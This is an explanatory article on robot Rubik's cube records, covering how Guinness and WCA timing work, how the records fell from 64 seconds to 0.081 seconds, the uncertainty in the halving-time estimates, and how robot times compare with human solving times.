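# Robot speedcubing records: how solving times fell from minutes to milliseconds, and what the trend can and cannot forecast

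## What is being timed when a robot solves a Rubik's cube?

The Hungarian sculptor Ernő Rubik invented the Rubik's cube, a mechanical puzzle, in 1974. Speedcubing is the sport of solving it against the clock, and engineers have been building machines to do the same for nearly two decades. The World Cube Association (WCA) runs the competitions for people and keeps their official times, while Guinness World Records certifies the times set by machines. The robot record stood at one minute and four seconds in 2009, according to Senda, in *Japanese company's robot solves a puzzle cube in 0.305 seconds*. It is now 0.081 seconds, set on 26 November 2026 by a machine from the Japanese manufacturer Mitsubishi Electric, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest robot to solve a puzzle cube*. The fastest solve by a person took 2.51 seconds, according to HotNews.ro's *Un robot japonez a rezolvat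 cubul Rubik mai repede decât o clipire*. The robot's time and the person's time do not cover the same work, so it matters what each one includes.

### The cube and its moves

A standard cube has six faces of nine coloured squares, 54 squares in all. The six centre pieces are attached to a core inside the cube. They rotate but never move relative to one another, so the colour of each centre determines the colour of its solved face. The other 20 pieces move around the centres. Eight are corners, which show three colours each, and 12 are edges, which show two. No two pieces have the same set of colours.

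A Rubik's cube has 8! × 3⁷ × 12! × 2¹¹ ÷ 2 possible positions, or about 4.3 × 10¹⁹. The eight corners can be arranged in 8! ways, and each can be twisted three ways, but the twists of seven determine the eighth, so the corners contribute 8! × 3⁷. By the same reasoning, the twelve edges, which can each be flipped two ways, contribute 12! × 2¹¹. The product is halved because no sequence of turns can swap two pieces and leave the rest in place. That many cubes would cover the Earth in 275 layers, according to the German chip maker Infineon's *World record* (2016).

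Cubers count moves in two ways. In the face-turn count, a quarter turn (90 degrees in either direction) and a half turn (180 degrees) are one move each. In the quarter-turn count, a half turn is two moves. A solution with 16 quarter turns and 4 half turns is therefore 20 moves long by the first count and 24 by the second. Every position can be solved in at most 20 face turns or 26 quarter turns, and some positions need that many. Cubers call this maximum God's number. Move counts below are in face turns unless noted otherwise.

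The time a robot takes is not quite proportional to the number of moves, whether a half turn counts as one move or two. If a motor accelerates through the first half of a rotation and brakes through the second, without reaching its top speed, a 180-degree turn takes √2 (about 1.4) times as long as a 90-degree turn.

### From the first picture to the last turn

A robot's solve has four stages: image capture, colour recognition, solution search and turning. *Core Technologies of Cube Solving Robot and Coil Winding Machine* (Nakaue, 2024) describes these stages for TOKUFASTbot, the machine with which Mitsubishi Electric first took the record. Two cameras, each pointed at a corner of the cube to capture three faces, start taking images at the start signal. A program on an industrial computer sorts the squares into six colours. It also infers the colours of squares that the cameras cannot see,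 using the visible colours to rule out most of the pieces that could be there. From these colours, a program called the solver works out a list of moves, which the computer translates into commands for six motors. Each motor turns one face through a claw that fits into the centre square. The advantage of this layout, called direct drive, is that the machine never has to release and regrip the cube.

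The cube's faces turn only in the last stage. Overhead is all the time during the timed solve when nothing is turning, including the time commands take to reach the motors and any pauses between turns.

Turns can overlap in two ways. Opposite faces share no pieces, so a robot can turn the left and right faces at once, and Nakaue's solving program looks for such pairs. A robot can also use corner cutting, which means starting to turn one face before an adjacent face has finished turning. This tends to jam an ordinary cube. The chip designer Arm (2014) explained that CUBESTORMER 3, a robot built around one of its processors, used a speed cube that tolerates a twist before the sides have fully lined up.

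Put together, these parts give an identity that holds for every robot solve:

**total time = overhead + sum of turn times − time saved by overlapping turns**

A hypothetical robot has an overhead of 60 milliseconds and takes 10 milliseconds for a quarter turn (its turn time) and 15 for a half turn. Its solver returns the 20-move solution from above, which has 16 quarter turns and 4 half turns. Made one after another, these turns would take 160 + 60 = 220 milliseconds. Twice in the solution, the robot can make quarter turns of two opposite faces at the same time, which saves 20 milliseconds. Corner cutting saves 2 milliseconds at each of ten other points, or another 20. The total is 60 + 220 − 40 = 240 milliseconds, a quarter of which is overhead.

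Suppose an engineer fits motors that turn twice as fast, and the savings from overlap shrink in proportion. Turning time falls from 180 milliseconds to 90 and the total falls to 150, so the unchanged 60 milliseconds of overhead make up 40 percent of the solve. Halving the original robot's overhead instead would have reduced the total only to 210 milliseconds. Which part is worth improving depends on how much time each part still takes after earlier improvements.

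The identity also explains why a builder might accept a longer solution. For this robot an extra quarter turn adds at most 10 milliseconds, so a solver that takes 15 milliseconds longer to save one move makes the robot slower. According to Infineon, whose chips ran the 2016 record machine Sub1 Reloaded, its builder Albert Beer accepted a few extra moves to get a better time. The record solve took 21 moves, one more than the maximum needed for any position.

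### The robot's clock

Beer's machines also show how Guinness times a robot. His earlier one, Sub1, made its record attempt in Munich in January 2016. *Sub1*, an article on the news site IBTimes UK, gives the order of events. A computer generated a random scramble, and the scrambled cube went into the machine. Pressing the start button moved two shutters away from the webcams. A laptop took two pictures, identified the colours and computed a solution only after the shutters had moved. The official time of 0.887 seconds runs from the press of the button to the end of the last move, so it includes the opening of the shutters. Sub1 Reloaded's record also includes the reading of the stickers, according to the technology site Digital Trends.

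The shutters prevent a head start. A robot that could see the cube before the clock started could compute the solution in advance, leaving only the turns to be timed. The invented robot above would drop from 240 milliseconds to 180 or slightly more without any improvement to the machine. Popular Science reports the same precaution for the larger 4×4×4 cube, on which Matthew and Thomas Pidden set a record (since beaten) with a robot whose webcams stayed behind plastic shutters until the timer started. Matthew Pidden told the Romanian newspaper Libertatea that the brothers pulled the shutters away by hand at the start of each attempt, and that the laptop had no connection to outside networks. Removing shutters by hand is harmless in a 45-second solve, but in a 0.081-second solve the hand movement would take longer than everything else, so a machine that fast needs its start signal, cameras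 and clock to be closely synchronized.

Guinness borrows from the rules for human solvers when it checks the cube and the scramble. Swatman reports in *Robot breaks world record solving Rubik's cube in 0.637 seconds* that Guinness confirmed both the cube and the scrambling met WCA standards before ratifying Sub1 Reloaded's time. A random scramble keeps a team from choosing a position with a short solution or loading the moves beforehand. Attempts still vary in difficulty, since some random positions need fewer moves than others. In its entry for the current record, Guinness describes the scramble as exceptionally difficult but doesn't say how many moves the robot made.

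Part of a robot's record time may be due to the cube, which evidently doesn't have to be a standard shop model. IBTimes UK describes the cube Sub1 used as a "WCA-conform modified speed cube". The World Cube Association's *WCA Regulations* require a puzzle to have the same moves, states and solutions as the original, one colour per face and no electronic components, so a cube with a stronger core or reshaped pieces can still conform. Popular Science's *College students demolish world record for fastest Rubik's cube robot* describes the changes made by students at Purdue University in the United States, who set an official time of 0.103 seconds. Their cubes kept breaking apart, so they fitted a custom-built core and adjusted the individual blocks.

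Teams also get more than one try. Mitsubishi Electric's first official attempt in 2024 ended when the cube jammed, and Senda reports that the second set the record of 0.305 seconds. The Pidden brothers ran their robot six times, breaking the old record on the third run and their own on the sixth. These cases don't show whether Guinness limits the number of attempts, but a record can be the best of several runs, so it is little evidence of how often the robot finishes a solve. The 0.081-second solve came on a first attempt, which is a stronger result than the same time on a sixth.

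### The person's clock

A robot could not enter a World Cube Association (WCA) competition. The regulations open events to any "person" and forbid competitors to use electronics other than the timer or a stopwatch while inspecting or solving. Competitors bring their own cubes, which an official scrambles by following a set sequence of moves. The WCA recommends giving everyone in a group the same sequences. According to the *WCA Guidelines* (2016), organisers should generally keep the sequences secret during the competition and publish them together afterwards.

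The next steps have no counterpart in the robot's procedure. The cubing site Ruwix describes them in *The Guide to WCA Solves*. The judge uncovers the scrambled cube, and the competitor may pick it up and study it for up to 15 seconds without turning any face. The judge calls out at 8 and 12 seconds. The competitor then puts the cube down on the mat and rests their fingertips on the timer's sensors. A green light comes on, and the clock starts when the competitor's hands leave the sensors. It stops when the competitor has solved the cube and puts both hands back on the timer.

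The robot's time includes seeing the cube and planning the whole solution, while the person's time excludes up to 15 seconds of inspection. That allowance is about six times as long as a 2.51-second solve.

Competitors do only some of their thinking before the clock starts. Ruwix advises using the inspection to plan the first stage of the solve, and competitors must work out anything they haven't planned by then during the timed solve, mostly while their hands are already turning the cube. The human time also includes the small movements of the hands from the timer to the cube and back, which a direct-drive robot never makes. In terms of the identity, inspection removes a large amount of overhead from the human time, and the hand-operated timer adds a small amount back.

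### What makes a time official

Guinness calls the robot category "fastest robot to solve a puzzle cube", although most reports say Rubik's cube. IET's *Mitsubishi robot sets Guinness World Record for solving Rubik's Cube*, an article on the site of a British engineering institution, uses "puzzle cube" for the record and "Rubik's Cube" for the object the robot solved. The Japanese news blog SoraNews24's *Mitsubishi develops robot that solves Rubik's Cube-style puzzle in 0.305 seconds* (2024) suggests, from Guinness's wording, that the robot may have turned another brand of cube. But "puzzle cube" is probably just the general term Guinness now prefers. Guinness's earlier report on Sub1 Reloaded, by Swatman, had "Rubik's Cube" in the category name, and Guinness has since used the newer wording for people too. Guinness World Records' *Meet the puzzle cube master who's so good at solving* uses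 "rotating puzzle cube" for a blindfolded solving record.

A robot's time becomes an official record when Guinness ratifies it, which can be well after the event. When Sub1 Reloaded ran in November 2016, Guinness announced only that the machine appeared to have beaten the record. According to *Has this robot just set a new Rubik's cube world record?* (Swatman, 2016), Guinness was still waiting for evidence that the attempt had followed the rules. It confirmed the record later. The 0.38-second solve by a robot from Ben Katz and Jared Di Carlo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also had to wait for ratification. New Atlas still treated the time as unofficial in 2018, but by 2024 it was the certified record that Mitsubishi Electric set out to beat. The WCA applies a similar rule to people. When an earlier human record fell, Digital Trends noted that faster solves existed but did not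 count if they happened outside a sanctioned competition.

Other times are documented only on video. In January 2016 the software engineer Jay Flatland showed a robot on YouTube that solved the cube in as little as 1.04 seconds, according to WGBH's *Don't Blink! Robot Solves Rubik's Cube In Just Over 1 Second* (2016). For that run he covered the cameras with a sheet of paper while he scrambled the cube by hand. He plainly meant to be fair, but a hand scramble is not random in the WCA's sense.

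TOKUFASTbot is the clearest example of how much video and official times can differ. SoraNews24 points to a demonstration video in which the robot solved a cube in 0.204 seconds. Its official attempt took 0.305 seconds, about 50% longer, which SoraNews24 attributes to the different standards that applied once Guinness was judging. Yet Senda writes that the team had never matched the official time in practice. Both accounts can be true if the video's clock covered less of the solve, or if the team made the video afterwards. The first explanation is a guess, but it fits the robot's speed. Mitsubishi Electric gives 9 milliseconds per quarter turn, so 20 quarter turns would take 180 milliseconds, and a clock that ran only while the faces were turning would show about 0.204 seconds. With a gap this large, listing a video time among official ones could make a change in timing method look like a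 year's progress.

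## How fast have the robot records fallen, and how evenly?

Guinness has ratified at least eleven robot times on the standard cube, from 64 seconds in January 2009 to 0.081 seconds in November 2026, a roughly 790-fold reduction. On average, the record halved about every 22 months, but it fell unevenly. It dropped by only a fifth over about six years, then by two-thirds in the eleven months to April 2025.

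### Before the official records

The first cube robots date from the early 1980s. In *Cubebot*, an email to fellow enthusiasts, Hoey (1982) quoted a newspaper photo caption about a robot that University of Illinois students had built. Its computer could work out a solution in 0.2 seconds, but its mechanical hands then needed about 12 minutes to make an average of 110 moves, or about six and a half seconds per move.

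*Robot to Solve Rubik's Cube* (1983) describes a faster machine, the Cubot, from the American research organisation Battelle. It took less than three minutes to read the colours, compute a solution and turn the faces, the same tasks a modern record holder performs. Hobbyists' Lego solvers of the 2000s also took minutes.

RuBot II set its official record of 64 seconds on 8 January 2009, according to *Guinness Book World Record Set By Rubik's Cube Robocracker* (Cordrey, 2009). Its inventor, Pete Redmond from Dublin, had been confident of a time under 60 seconds. RuBot II was less than three times as fast as the Cubot had been 26 years earlier. Judging by those two times, the best time took at least 17 years to halve, though faster machines may well have existed without anyone timing them officially.

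Progress then became much quicker, and at first most of it was unofficial. In *Rubot II, The Cubinator*, Beale posted a video he had shot at a New York fair in 2010, in which Redmond's robot finished in 18.2 seconds. *10.69 seconds* (2011), a news item from Swinburne University of Technology in Australia, treats that run as the best in the world as of October 2010. It reports that six Swinburne students had beaten that time with a robot called Ruby and were applying to Guinness for recognition. TechSpot (2011) found two filmed times for Ruby, 10.18 and 10.69 seconds, both including the time to scan the cube. The university had evidently announced the slower one. Whether or not Guinness recognized Ruby's time, the British engineers David Gilday and Mike Dobson beat it in November 2011, when they took the official record to 5.270 seconds with CubeStormer II, a Lego robot that used a smartphone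 as its computer.

### The records in order

The main times, official and unofficial, are these. Where only the date of a report or video is known, the date is marked "by".

| Date of run | Robot | Builder | Place | Time | Ratified by Guinness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| by Apr 1982 | (unnamed) | University of Illinois students | Urbana, US | about 12 min | No |
| by Feb 1983 | Cubot | Battelle | US | under 3 min | No |
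| 8 Jan 2009 | RuBot II | Pete Redmond | – | 64 s | Yes |
| 2010 | RuBot II | Pete Redmond | New York | 18.2 s | No, video |
| by May 2011 | Ruby | Swinburne students | Australia | 10.69 s | Applied for |
| 11 Nov 2011 | CubeStormer II | Gilday and Dobson | London | 5.270 s | Yes |
| 15 Mar 2014 | CUBESTORMER 3 | Gilday and Dobson | Birmingham, UK | 3.253 s | Yes |
| Oct 2015 | (unnamed) | Zackary Gromko | Bradenton, Florida | 2.39 s | Yes |
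| by Jan 2016 | (unnamed) | Jay Flatland and Paul Rose | Kansas City, US | 1.04 s | No, video |
| Jan 2016 | Sub1 | Albert Beer | Munich | 0.887 s | Yes |
| Feb 2016 | (unnamed) | Jay Flatland and Paul Rose | US | 0.9 s | Yes |
| Nov 2016 | Sub1 Reloaded | Albert Beer | Munich | 0.637 s | Yes, in 2017 |
| 2018 | (unnamed) | Ben Katz and Jared Di Carlo, MIT | US | 0.38 s | Yes, by 2024 |
| 7 May 2024 | TOKUFASTbot | Mitsubishi Electric | Japan | 0.204 s | No, video |
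| 21 May 2024 | TOKUFASTbot | Mitsubishi Electric | Hyogo, Japan | 0.305 s | Yes |
| 21 Apr 2025 | Purdubik's Cube | Purdue University students | US | 0.103 s | Yes |
| 26 Nov 2026 | TOKUFASTbot Ver.2 | Mitsubishi Electric | Nagoya, Japan | 0.081 s | Yes |

Sub1's record run in early 2016 almost certainly came before that of the software engineers Flatland and Rose, although Guinness World Records describes Sub1 as breaking the pair's record. Sub1 ran 0.887 seconds in Munich in January. Late that month, Flatland and Rose were hoping for certification the following week, according to NPR's *Don't Blink* (2016). Guinness credited them with 0.9 seconds and confirmed Sub1's time a few weeks later.

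Dating each record by when the run took place better shows what machines could do at the time. Dated this way, the 0.9-second solve was never the fastest official one, which leaves ten records from 2009 to 2026.

### Working out the halving time

The halving time is the time in which a record would fall by half if it fell at a constant percentage rate:

**halving time = elapsed time ÷ log₂(old time ÷ new time)**

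The record fell from 64 seconds on 8 January 2009 to 0.081 seconds on 26 November 2026, a factor of 790. That is 9.63 halvings (log₂ 790) in 214.6 months, or one every 22.3 months on average.

Doing the same for shorter periods gives very different answers:

| Period | Record at start and end | Months | Halvings | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2009 – Nov 2011 | 64 s → 5.270 s | 34.1 | 3.60 | 9.5 months |
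| Nov 2011 – Nov 2016 | 5.270 s → 0.637 s | 60 | 3.05 | 20 months |
| Nov 2016 – May 2024 | 0.637 s → 0.305 s | 90.4 | 1.06 | 7.1 years |
| May 2024 – Apr 2025 | 0.305 s → 0.103 s | 11 | 1.57 | 7 months |
| Apr 2025 – Nov 2026 | 0.103 s → 0.081 s | 19.2 | 0.35 | 4.6 years |
| Whole series | 64 s → 0.081 s | 214.6 | 9.63 | 22 months |

The longest halving time is about twelve times the shortest. Only one of the five periods, 2011 to 2016, has a halving time within two months of the overall figure, and that match is a coincidence.

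### What a log plot would show

On an ordinary graph with seconds on the vertical axis, the drop from 64 to 5.27 seconds would take up 92 percent of the height. Every record from Sub1 Reloaded onwards would lie in the bottom one percent, where 0.637 and 0.081 seconds would be indistinguishable. A logarithmic plot gives every halving the same height, so the step from 64 to 32 seconds looks as large as the step from 0.162 to 0.081. A record falling at a constant percentage rate would form a straight line, and a steeper line would mean a shorter halving time.

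The robot records have fallen unevenly. They fell steeply until 2011 and then more gradually until the autumn of 2015. Around the start of 2016, the record dropped from 2.39 to 0.887 seconds in about three months. It kept falling until 2018, barely changed until May 2024, and then dropped sharply to Purdue's 0.103 seconds, followed by one small improvement.

The unofficial times fill in part of the first drop. As times fell from 64 to 18.2 to 10.69 to 5.27 seconds, the halving time shortened from roughly twelve months to nine and then six. So the early fall was probably fairly continuous and sped up, although it looks like a single sudden drop in the official records alone.

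The 2016 drop accounts for 1.43 of the 3.05 halvings between 2011 and 2016. Outside that winter, the remaining 57 months contain 1.62 halvings, which gives a halving time of 35 months instead of 20. The 20-month figure averages a slow stretch and a jump, and the record never fell at that rate for long.

Progress also slowed within the 2016 to 2024 period, which had an overall halving time of seven years. The halving time was between 18 and 35 months from Sub1 Reloaded to the MIT machine, depending on the date in 2018 assigned to the MIT run, and between 17 and 20 years from the MIT machine to TOKUFASTbot.

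The three fastest stretches (January 2009 to November 2011, the winter of 2015–16, and May 2024 to April 2025) total four years and contain 6.6 of the 9.6 halvings. Measured this way, more than two-thirds of the progress took place in less than a quarter of the time.

### Why the steps are so uneven

Few people have tried to break the record, and eight teams account for all eleven ratified times. Most were students or hobbyists, whose schedules had little to do with the state of motor and camera technology. Gilday and Dobson spent 18 months of their spare time on CUBESTORMER 3, according to Arm. *Robot created by American student solves a Rubik's cube* (Swatman, 2015) reports that Gromko was a school student who thought he was too slow at the puzzle himself. Flatland and Rose had bought a 3D printer and were looking for something to do with it. They began building in August 2015, about half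 a year before they set their official time.

The long level stretch before 2024 seems to have ended in much the same way. Tokui, the Mitsubishi Electric engineer who led the project, told Senda that he had watched videos of the previous record holder and judged his company's motor to be better. He was confident from the start that his robot would be faster. This suggests that the record had stood for so long partly because nobody with the right equipment had taken an interest, though it doesn't prove that somebody could have built TOKUFASTbot in 2019.

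The three largest drops all came from new teams with new machines. CubeStormer II cut the official record by a factor of 12, the Purdue students by a factor of 3, and Beer's Sub1 by a factor of 2.7. Gilday and Dobson cut their own record by a factor of 1.6, and Beer cut his by a factor of 1.4. But new teams did not always cut the record by much. Gromko's time was only about a quarter shorter than the one it replaced, and TOKUFASTbot's first record was a fifth shorter.

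The record for the larger 4×4×4 cube has fallen much more slowly, though the comparison is rough. On the same day in March 2014 that CUBESTORMER 3 set its record, another of Gilday's robots solved a 4×4×4 in 1 minute 18.68 seconds, according to Guinness World Records' *Cubestormer 3 robot shatters Rubik's Cube world record*. That time stood for eleven years, until the Pidden brothers' 45.30 seconds in May 2025, a rate of improvement that would halve the record in 14 years. Over the same period, the 3×3×3 record fell from 3.253 to 0.103 seconds, halving every 27 months on average.

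Motors, cameras and computers improved equally for builders of both kinds of robot. Part of the difference is mechanical, because six motors fixed to the centres of a 4×4×4's faces can't turn its inner layers. But there was only one successful challenge in eleven years, so a lack of competition must explain some of the difference too.

### Why ten records give no precise rate

The 22-month halving time uses only the oldest and newest of the ten records, so it depends heavily on the starting record. Starting from CubeStormer II in 2011 gives 30 months, and starting from Sub1 Reloaded in November 2016 gives about 40. There is no strong reason to start from RuBot II, which was only the earliest robot with an official time and was slow even by the standards of the following year.

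Fitting a straight line to all ten records on the log plot by least squares, with the MIT machine dated to mid-2018, gives a halving time of 26 months (the usual 95 percent confidence interval is 20 to 38 months). RuBot II took almost four times as long as the time given by the fitted line. Sub1, Sub1 Reloaded and the MIT machine each took slightly less than half the fitted time, while TOKUFASTbot in 2024 took more than twice the fitted time.

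Even that wide interval understates the uncertainty. The calculation assumes that the points scatter independently around the line, but each record must be lower than the one before. If one team sets a record far ahead of the line, the next one will be ahead of it too, as happened from 2016 to 2018. Ten records therefore carry less information than ten independent measurements would.

Measuring from one record to another also makes progress look faster, because the calculation always ends on the day of a new record. Measured from November 2016, the halving time on 20 May 2024 was ten years, because the standing record was still the MIT machine's 0.38 seconds. A day later, with TOKUFASTbot's certificate, it was seven years, although robots in general had not changed overnight. The 22-month figure has the same bias because it ends on the day of the Nagoya run.

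Across the ten records, the official time has halved roughly every two or three years on average, with a few fast bursts and one long pause. The records don't support an estimate precise to the nearest month.

### How good are the times?

Inconsistent timing is the most serious problem. TOKUFASTbot was much faster on video than in its Guinness attempt, most likely because timing started or stopped at a different point. *Установлен новый мировой рекорд по сборке кубика Рубика*, a Russian news item from rtraveler.ru, reports that the robot's creators acknowledged timing the video under different rules. Later improvements to the machine can't explain the gap, because Mitsubishi Electric (2024) dates its video to 7 May 2024, two weeks before the company received the certificate. The robot may therefore have been no slower in front of the judges.

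If the video time of 0.204 seconds is used for 2024, the halving time for 2016 to 2024 falls from 7.1 years to 4.6, and the halving time for 2024 to 2025 rises from 7 months to nearly 12. This change in measurement alone would make both the long pause and the burst that followed look milder.

Such timing differences matter more as solves get shorter. The two TOKUFASTbot clocks differ by 101 milliseconds, which would have been negligible in RuBot II's 64-second solve. But 101 milliseconds is about as long as the Purdue robot's entire solve, and more than four times the 22 milliseconds by which Mitsubishi Electric beat Purdue. The latest two records therefore show which robot was faster only if Guinness started and stopped the clock at the same points in both attempts.

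It is also unclear whether the early times measure the same thing. By Cordrey's account, RuBot II took about 35 seconds to turn the faces after scanning the cube, so its official time of 64 seconds probably included the scan. It is less clear what the 18.2 seconds filmed in New York covered. If that time covered only the turning, it should be compared with the 35 seconds, which would mean Redmond had made his robot about twice as fast, not three and a half times as fast.

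### How good are the dates?

The Christian Science Monitor's *Robot sets new Rubik's Cube record* reports that Guinness did not confirm Sub1 Reloaded's November 2016 time until the following year. The Pidden brothers waited longer after running their 4×4×4 robot on 12 May 2025, and Guinness World Records published *Brothers smash record that stood for over a decade* (2026) on 10 March 2026. Mitsubishi Electric announced its latest record on 1 December 2026, only five days after the run.

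A lag of a few months has little effect on the halving time over a long period, but it matters more over a short one. If the Sub1 Reloaded record were dated March 2017, the halving time from 2011 to 2016 would rise from 20 months to 21. If Guinness had taken ten months to approve the Purdue time and dated the record from then, the 7-month halving time would have been 13 months.

The MIT machine's entry is the vaguest of the ten. O'Leary's MIT page, *Solving a Rubik's Cube in record time*, calls the machine's 0.38 seconds a new world record, and Mitsubishi Electric named the same time as the record it had beaten, but neither establishes when Guinness ratified it.

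### Errors in the press reports

Much of what is known about these records comes from newspapers and websites, which make mistakes. In January 2016 NPR still gave the robot record as 3.253 seconds, although Gromko had beaten it three months earlier. The Week's *See the robot that smashed the Rubik's Cube world record* (2014) dates CubeStormer II's record to October 2011, when the robot was already in the news, but the official attempt took place on 11 November. The same article dates CUBESTORMER 3's record to a Sunday, although Arm had already announced it on the Saturday.

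The Russian report wrongly attributes the MIT machine's 0.38 seconds to Mitsubishi Electric. The mistake may have come from the company's English release, which mentions "the previous record of 0.38 second" just before the certificate the company received, so the certificate can seem to be for the older time. New Atlas attributes the 0.38 seconds correctly but gives TOKUFASTbot's turn time as 0.9 milliseconds, a tenth of the true figure.

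Purdue's 0.103-second record was also misattributed in 2026. *Cubo di Rubik, robot da record*, in the Italian newspaper La Verità, credits it to Mitsubishi Electric and dates the company's announcement to 1 December, which is when Mitsubishi announced its time of 0.081 seconds. HotNews.ro correctly credits Purdue, as does Jorge (2026) in *Un robot de Mitsubishi resuelve el cubo de Rubik en 0,081 segundos*, who also gives the date of the Purdue run and the names of the four students.

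Reports also differ on the new robot's name. Jorge, who links to the company's own release, and Askanews' *Robot risolve il cubo di Rubik in un tempo record* call it "TOKUFASTbot Ver.2", while HotNews.ro and La Verità call it "TOKUFASTbot3 Ver. 2". The extra 3 may be a footnote number copied along with the name, but that is only a guess. A third machine is worth ruling out, because a TOKUFASTbot 3 would imply a TOKUFASTbot 2 whose times nobody has reported.

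None of these mistakes changes a time in the official series, but they could easily spoil a series compiled from a single article. A reader who took the records from La Verità, for example, would conclude that Mitsubishi Electric had broken only its own records.

### Did the rules stay the same?

Swatman reports that Guinness already required cubes and scrambles to meet World Cube Association standards for Gromko's attempt in 2015. It is uncertain whether Guinness checked RuBot II in the same way in 2009, so the first halving time may not be comparable with the later ones.

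Builders can also find new things that a rule allows while its wording stays the same. CUBESTORMER 3 held the cube from outside with four robotic hands. The robot in Flatland and Rose's video used a cube that WUNC's *Don't Blink* (2016) describes as "specially prepared", with small holes drilled into each side so that the motors could grip it securely. Because this robot and later the Purdue students' robot used modified cubes, the official times alone don't show how much of the improvement came from the cube and how much from the robot.

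## When did robots overtake the fastest people, and is the comparison fair?

CubeStormer II was the first robot to officially beat the human record. It solved the cube in 5.270 seconds on 11 November 2011, beating the 5.66 seconds set that June by the Australian Feliks Zemdegs. The robot record is now about 31 times as fast as the human one. Robots still overtook people in 2010 or 2011 under most reasonable ways of making the comparison fairer, but the size of today's gap depends heavily on letting robots have their motors fixed to the cube.

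### The human record since 1982

Nineteen people entered the first world championship, in Budapest in June 1982, and the American Minh Thai won with a solve of 22.95 seconds. These are the main steps since then, leaving out some of the smaller improvements:

| Date | Record holder | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Jun 1982 | Minh Thai | 22.95 s |
| Jan 2006 | Leyan Lo | 11.13 s |
| Jul 2008 | Erik Akkersdijk | 7.08 s |
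| Nov 2010 | Feliks Zemdegs | 6.77 s |
| Jun 2011 | Feliks Zemdegs | 5.66 s |
| Mar 2013 | Mats Valk | 5.55 s |
| Apr 2015 | Collin Burns | 5.25 s |
| Nov 2016 | Mats Valk | 4.74 s |
| Nov 2018 | Yusheng Du | 3.47 s |
| Jun 2023 | Max Park | 3.13 s |
| Feb 2025 | Yiheng Wang | 3.08 s |
| Apr 2025 | Xuanyi Geng | 3.05 s |
| Feb 2026 | Teodor Zajder | 2.76 s |
| Oct 2026 | Xuanyi Geng | 2.51 s |

The human record fell by a factor of 9.1 in 44.3 years, halving every 14 years on average, while the robot record halved every 22 months. But nobody could set an official time for much of that period, because competitions stopped after the early 1980s and resumed only in 2003. Since Lo's solve in 2006, the human record's average halving time has been a little under ten years.

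Like the robot record, the human one fell unevenly. It halved in the roughly five and a half years to June 2011, and has since fallen at a rate that would halve it every 13 years. Du's 3.47 seconds stood for more than four years. Wang and Geng then together took only 0.08 seconds off Park's time, and Ruwix's *Xuanyi Geng Broke the Rubik's Cube World Record with 3.05 Seconds!* (2025) says the event had begun to look dead. Ten months later Zajder, a nine-year-old from Poland, became the first person to finish in under three seconds, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to solve a 3x3x3 rotating puzzle cube*.

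### Why people got faster

A person's time is roughly the number of moves divided by the number of turns per second, plus any pauses to find the next pieces.

Thai solved the corners first, then the edges. Most of today's fastest solvers use a method called CFOP, which Jessica Fridrich, a competitor at the 1982 championship, published online in 1997. The letters stand for cross, first two layers, orientation and permutation. The solver makes a cross of four edges on one face, then completes the first two layers by inserting four corner-edge pairs. For the last layer, the solver recognises a pattern and carries out a memorised sequence of moves. There are 57 sequences for turning the pieces the right way up and 21 for moving them to their places. The whole solve takes about 55 to 60 moves.

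Some of the fastest solvers, including Geng, use an extension called ZB. It lets them finish the last pair and the entire last layer in two sequences, chosen from nearly 800 that they must memorise.

Memorised sequences also save time because the fingers can run through them without stopping. Between sequences, solvers rely on look-ahead, searching for the next pair while their hands insert the current one. They also plan more before the clock starts. According to *XuanYi Geng gets 1 4.32 3x3 average (2nd in the world)*, an article on a cube retailer's site, Geng regularly plans three of the four pairs during inspection and quite often all of the first two layers.

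Faster turning explains only part of the improvement in human times. David Gilday, who co-built CubeStormer II, calculated in *CubeStormer II* (2013) that Akkersdijk's 7.08-second solve required nearly 8 turns per second, assuming 55 turns, and that Zemdegs managed about 9 in his 5.66-second solve. According to *XuanYi Geng gets 1 4.32 3x3 average (2nd in the world)*, Geng often exceeds 10 turns per second. The record time has fallen by a factor of 2.8 since Akkersdijk's solve, so shorter solutions and fewer pauses must account for much of the rest.

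Cubes have also improved, with dozens of manufacturers competing to make ones that turn smoothly. Their effect is hard to isolate because speedcubers were getting better cubes and better methods at the same time.

The sport has also grown. The world championship had 88 competitors in 2003 and 1,864 in 2025. There were 12 official competitions in 2004 and more than 1,150 in 2018. A larger pool of competitors is more likely to include someone exceptionally talented. It also produces more solves, and the best of a million solves will usually be faster than the best of a thousand, even if nobody has improved.

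### One lucky solve or an average of five

A single-solve record depends on luck as well as skill. Once a CFOP solver has turned the last layer's pieces the right way up, they can be arranged in 4! × 4! ÷ 2 = 288 ways. Four of these need at most one more turn, so about one solve in 72 skips the final sequence by chance. An older copy of Geng's results profile, *Xuanyi Geng (耿暄一)*, lists 935 official attempts, in which a CFOP solver would expect about 13 such skips.

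The current record of 2.51 seconds almost certainly involved a short solution. At 10 turns per second, that is enough time for 25 moves. A typical 55-move solve in that time would need 22 turns per second, more than twice the speed reported for Geng.

Competitions rank most events by an average of five solves, which drops the fastest and slowest and takes the mean of the other three. Geng's 2.51-second solve came in a round where he averaged 3.87 seconds, and he placed only sixth in the final, according to Caraota Digital's *El sorprendente video donde un niño rompió récord* (2026). The difference is larger for Park, who averaged between 5.2 and 5.9 seconds in the 2025 rounds listed by the World Cube Association, two years after his 3.13-second record.

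The record average is 3.51 seconds, which Wang set in June 2026. Guinness World Records' *Fastest average time to solve a 3x3x3 rotating puzzle cube* lists his five times, which range from 3.39 to 4.61 seconds. *3x3 Rubik's Cube*, a history of the event, calls the average the more accurate measure of skill and gives the first record as Dan Knights's 20 seconds in August 2003. The record average has halved about every nine years since then, close to the rate for single solves since 2006. So people have become much faster, and luck has mostly affected the size and timing of individual improvements.

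### The race in 2011

Gilday and his partner Mike Dobson set out to beat the human record, which kept falling. When they began working together in late 2010, Dobson's original CubeStormer could already solve a cube in under 10 seconds. They aimed for under 7 seconds, which would have beaten Akkersdijk's 7.08. Zemdegs lowered the record to 6.77 in November and to 6.24 in May 2011. In June he solved a cube in 6.18 seconds and, hours later at the same competition, another in 5.66. Gilday recalls that he and Dobson then aimed for 5.5 seconds and worried that Zemdegs would beat his own record again.

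Robots overtook the fastest people in October 2011, when CubeStormer II solved a cube in 5.352 seconds on film, after several takes. Science Space & Robots' *CubeStormer II Solves Rubik's Cube Faster Than Feliks Zemdegs* (2011) reported on 22 October that no human or robot was faster. The robot then made about 200 solves in two days at a conference in California, at least three of them in under 5 seconds. A film crew recorded one at 4.762 seconds. Guinness World Records (2011) recognised the 5.270-second solve from the London attempt in November.

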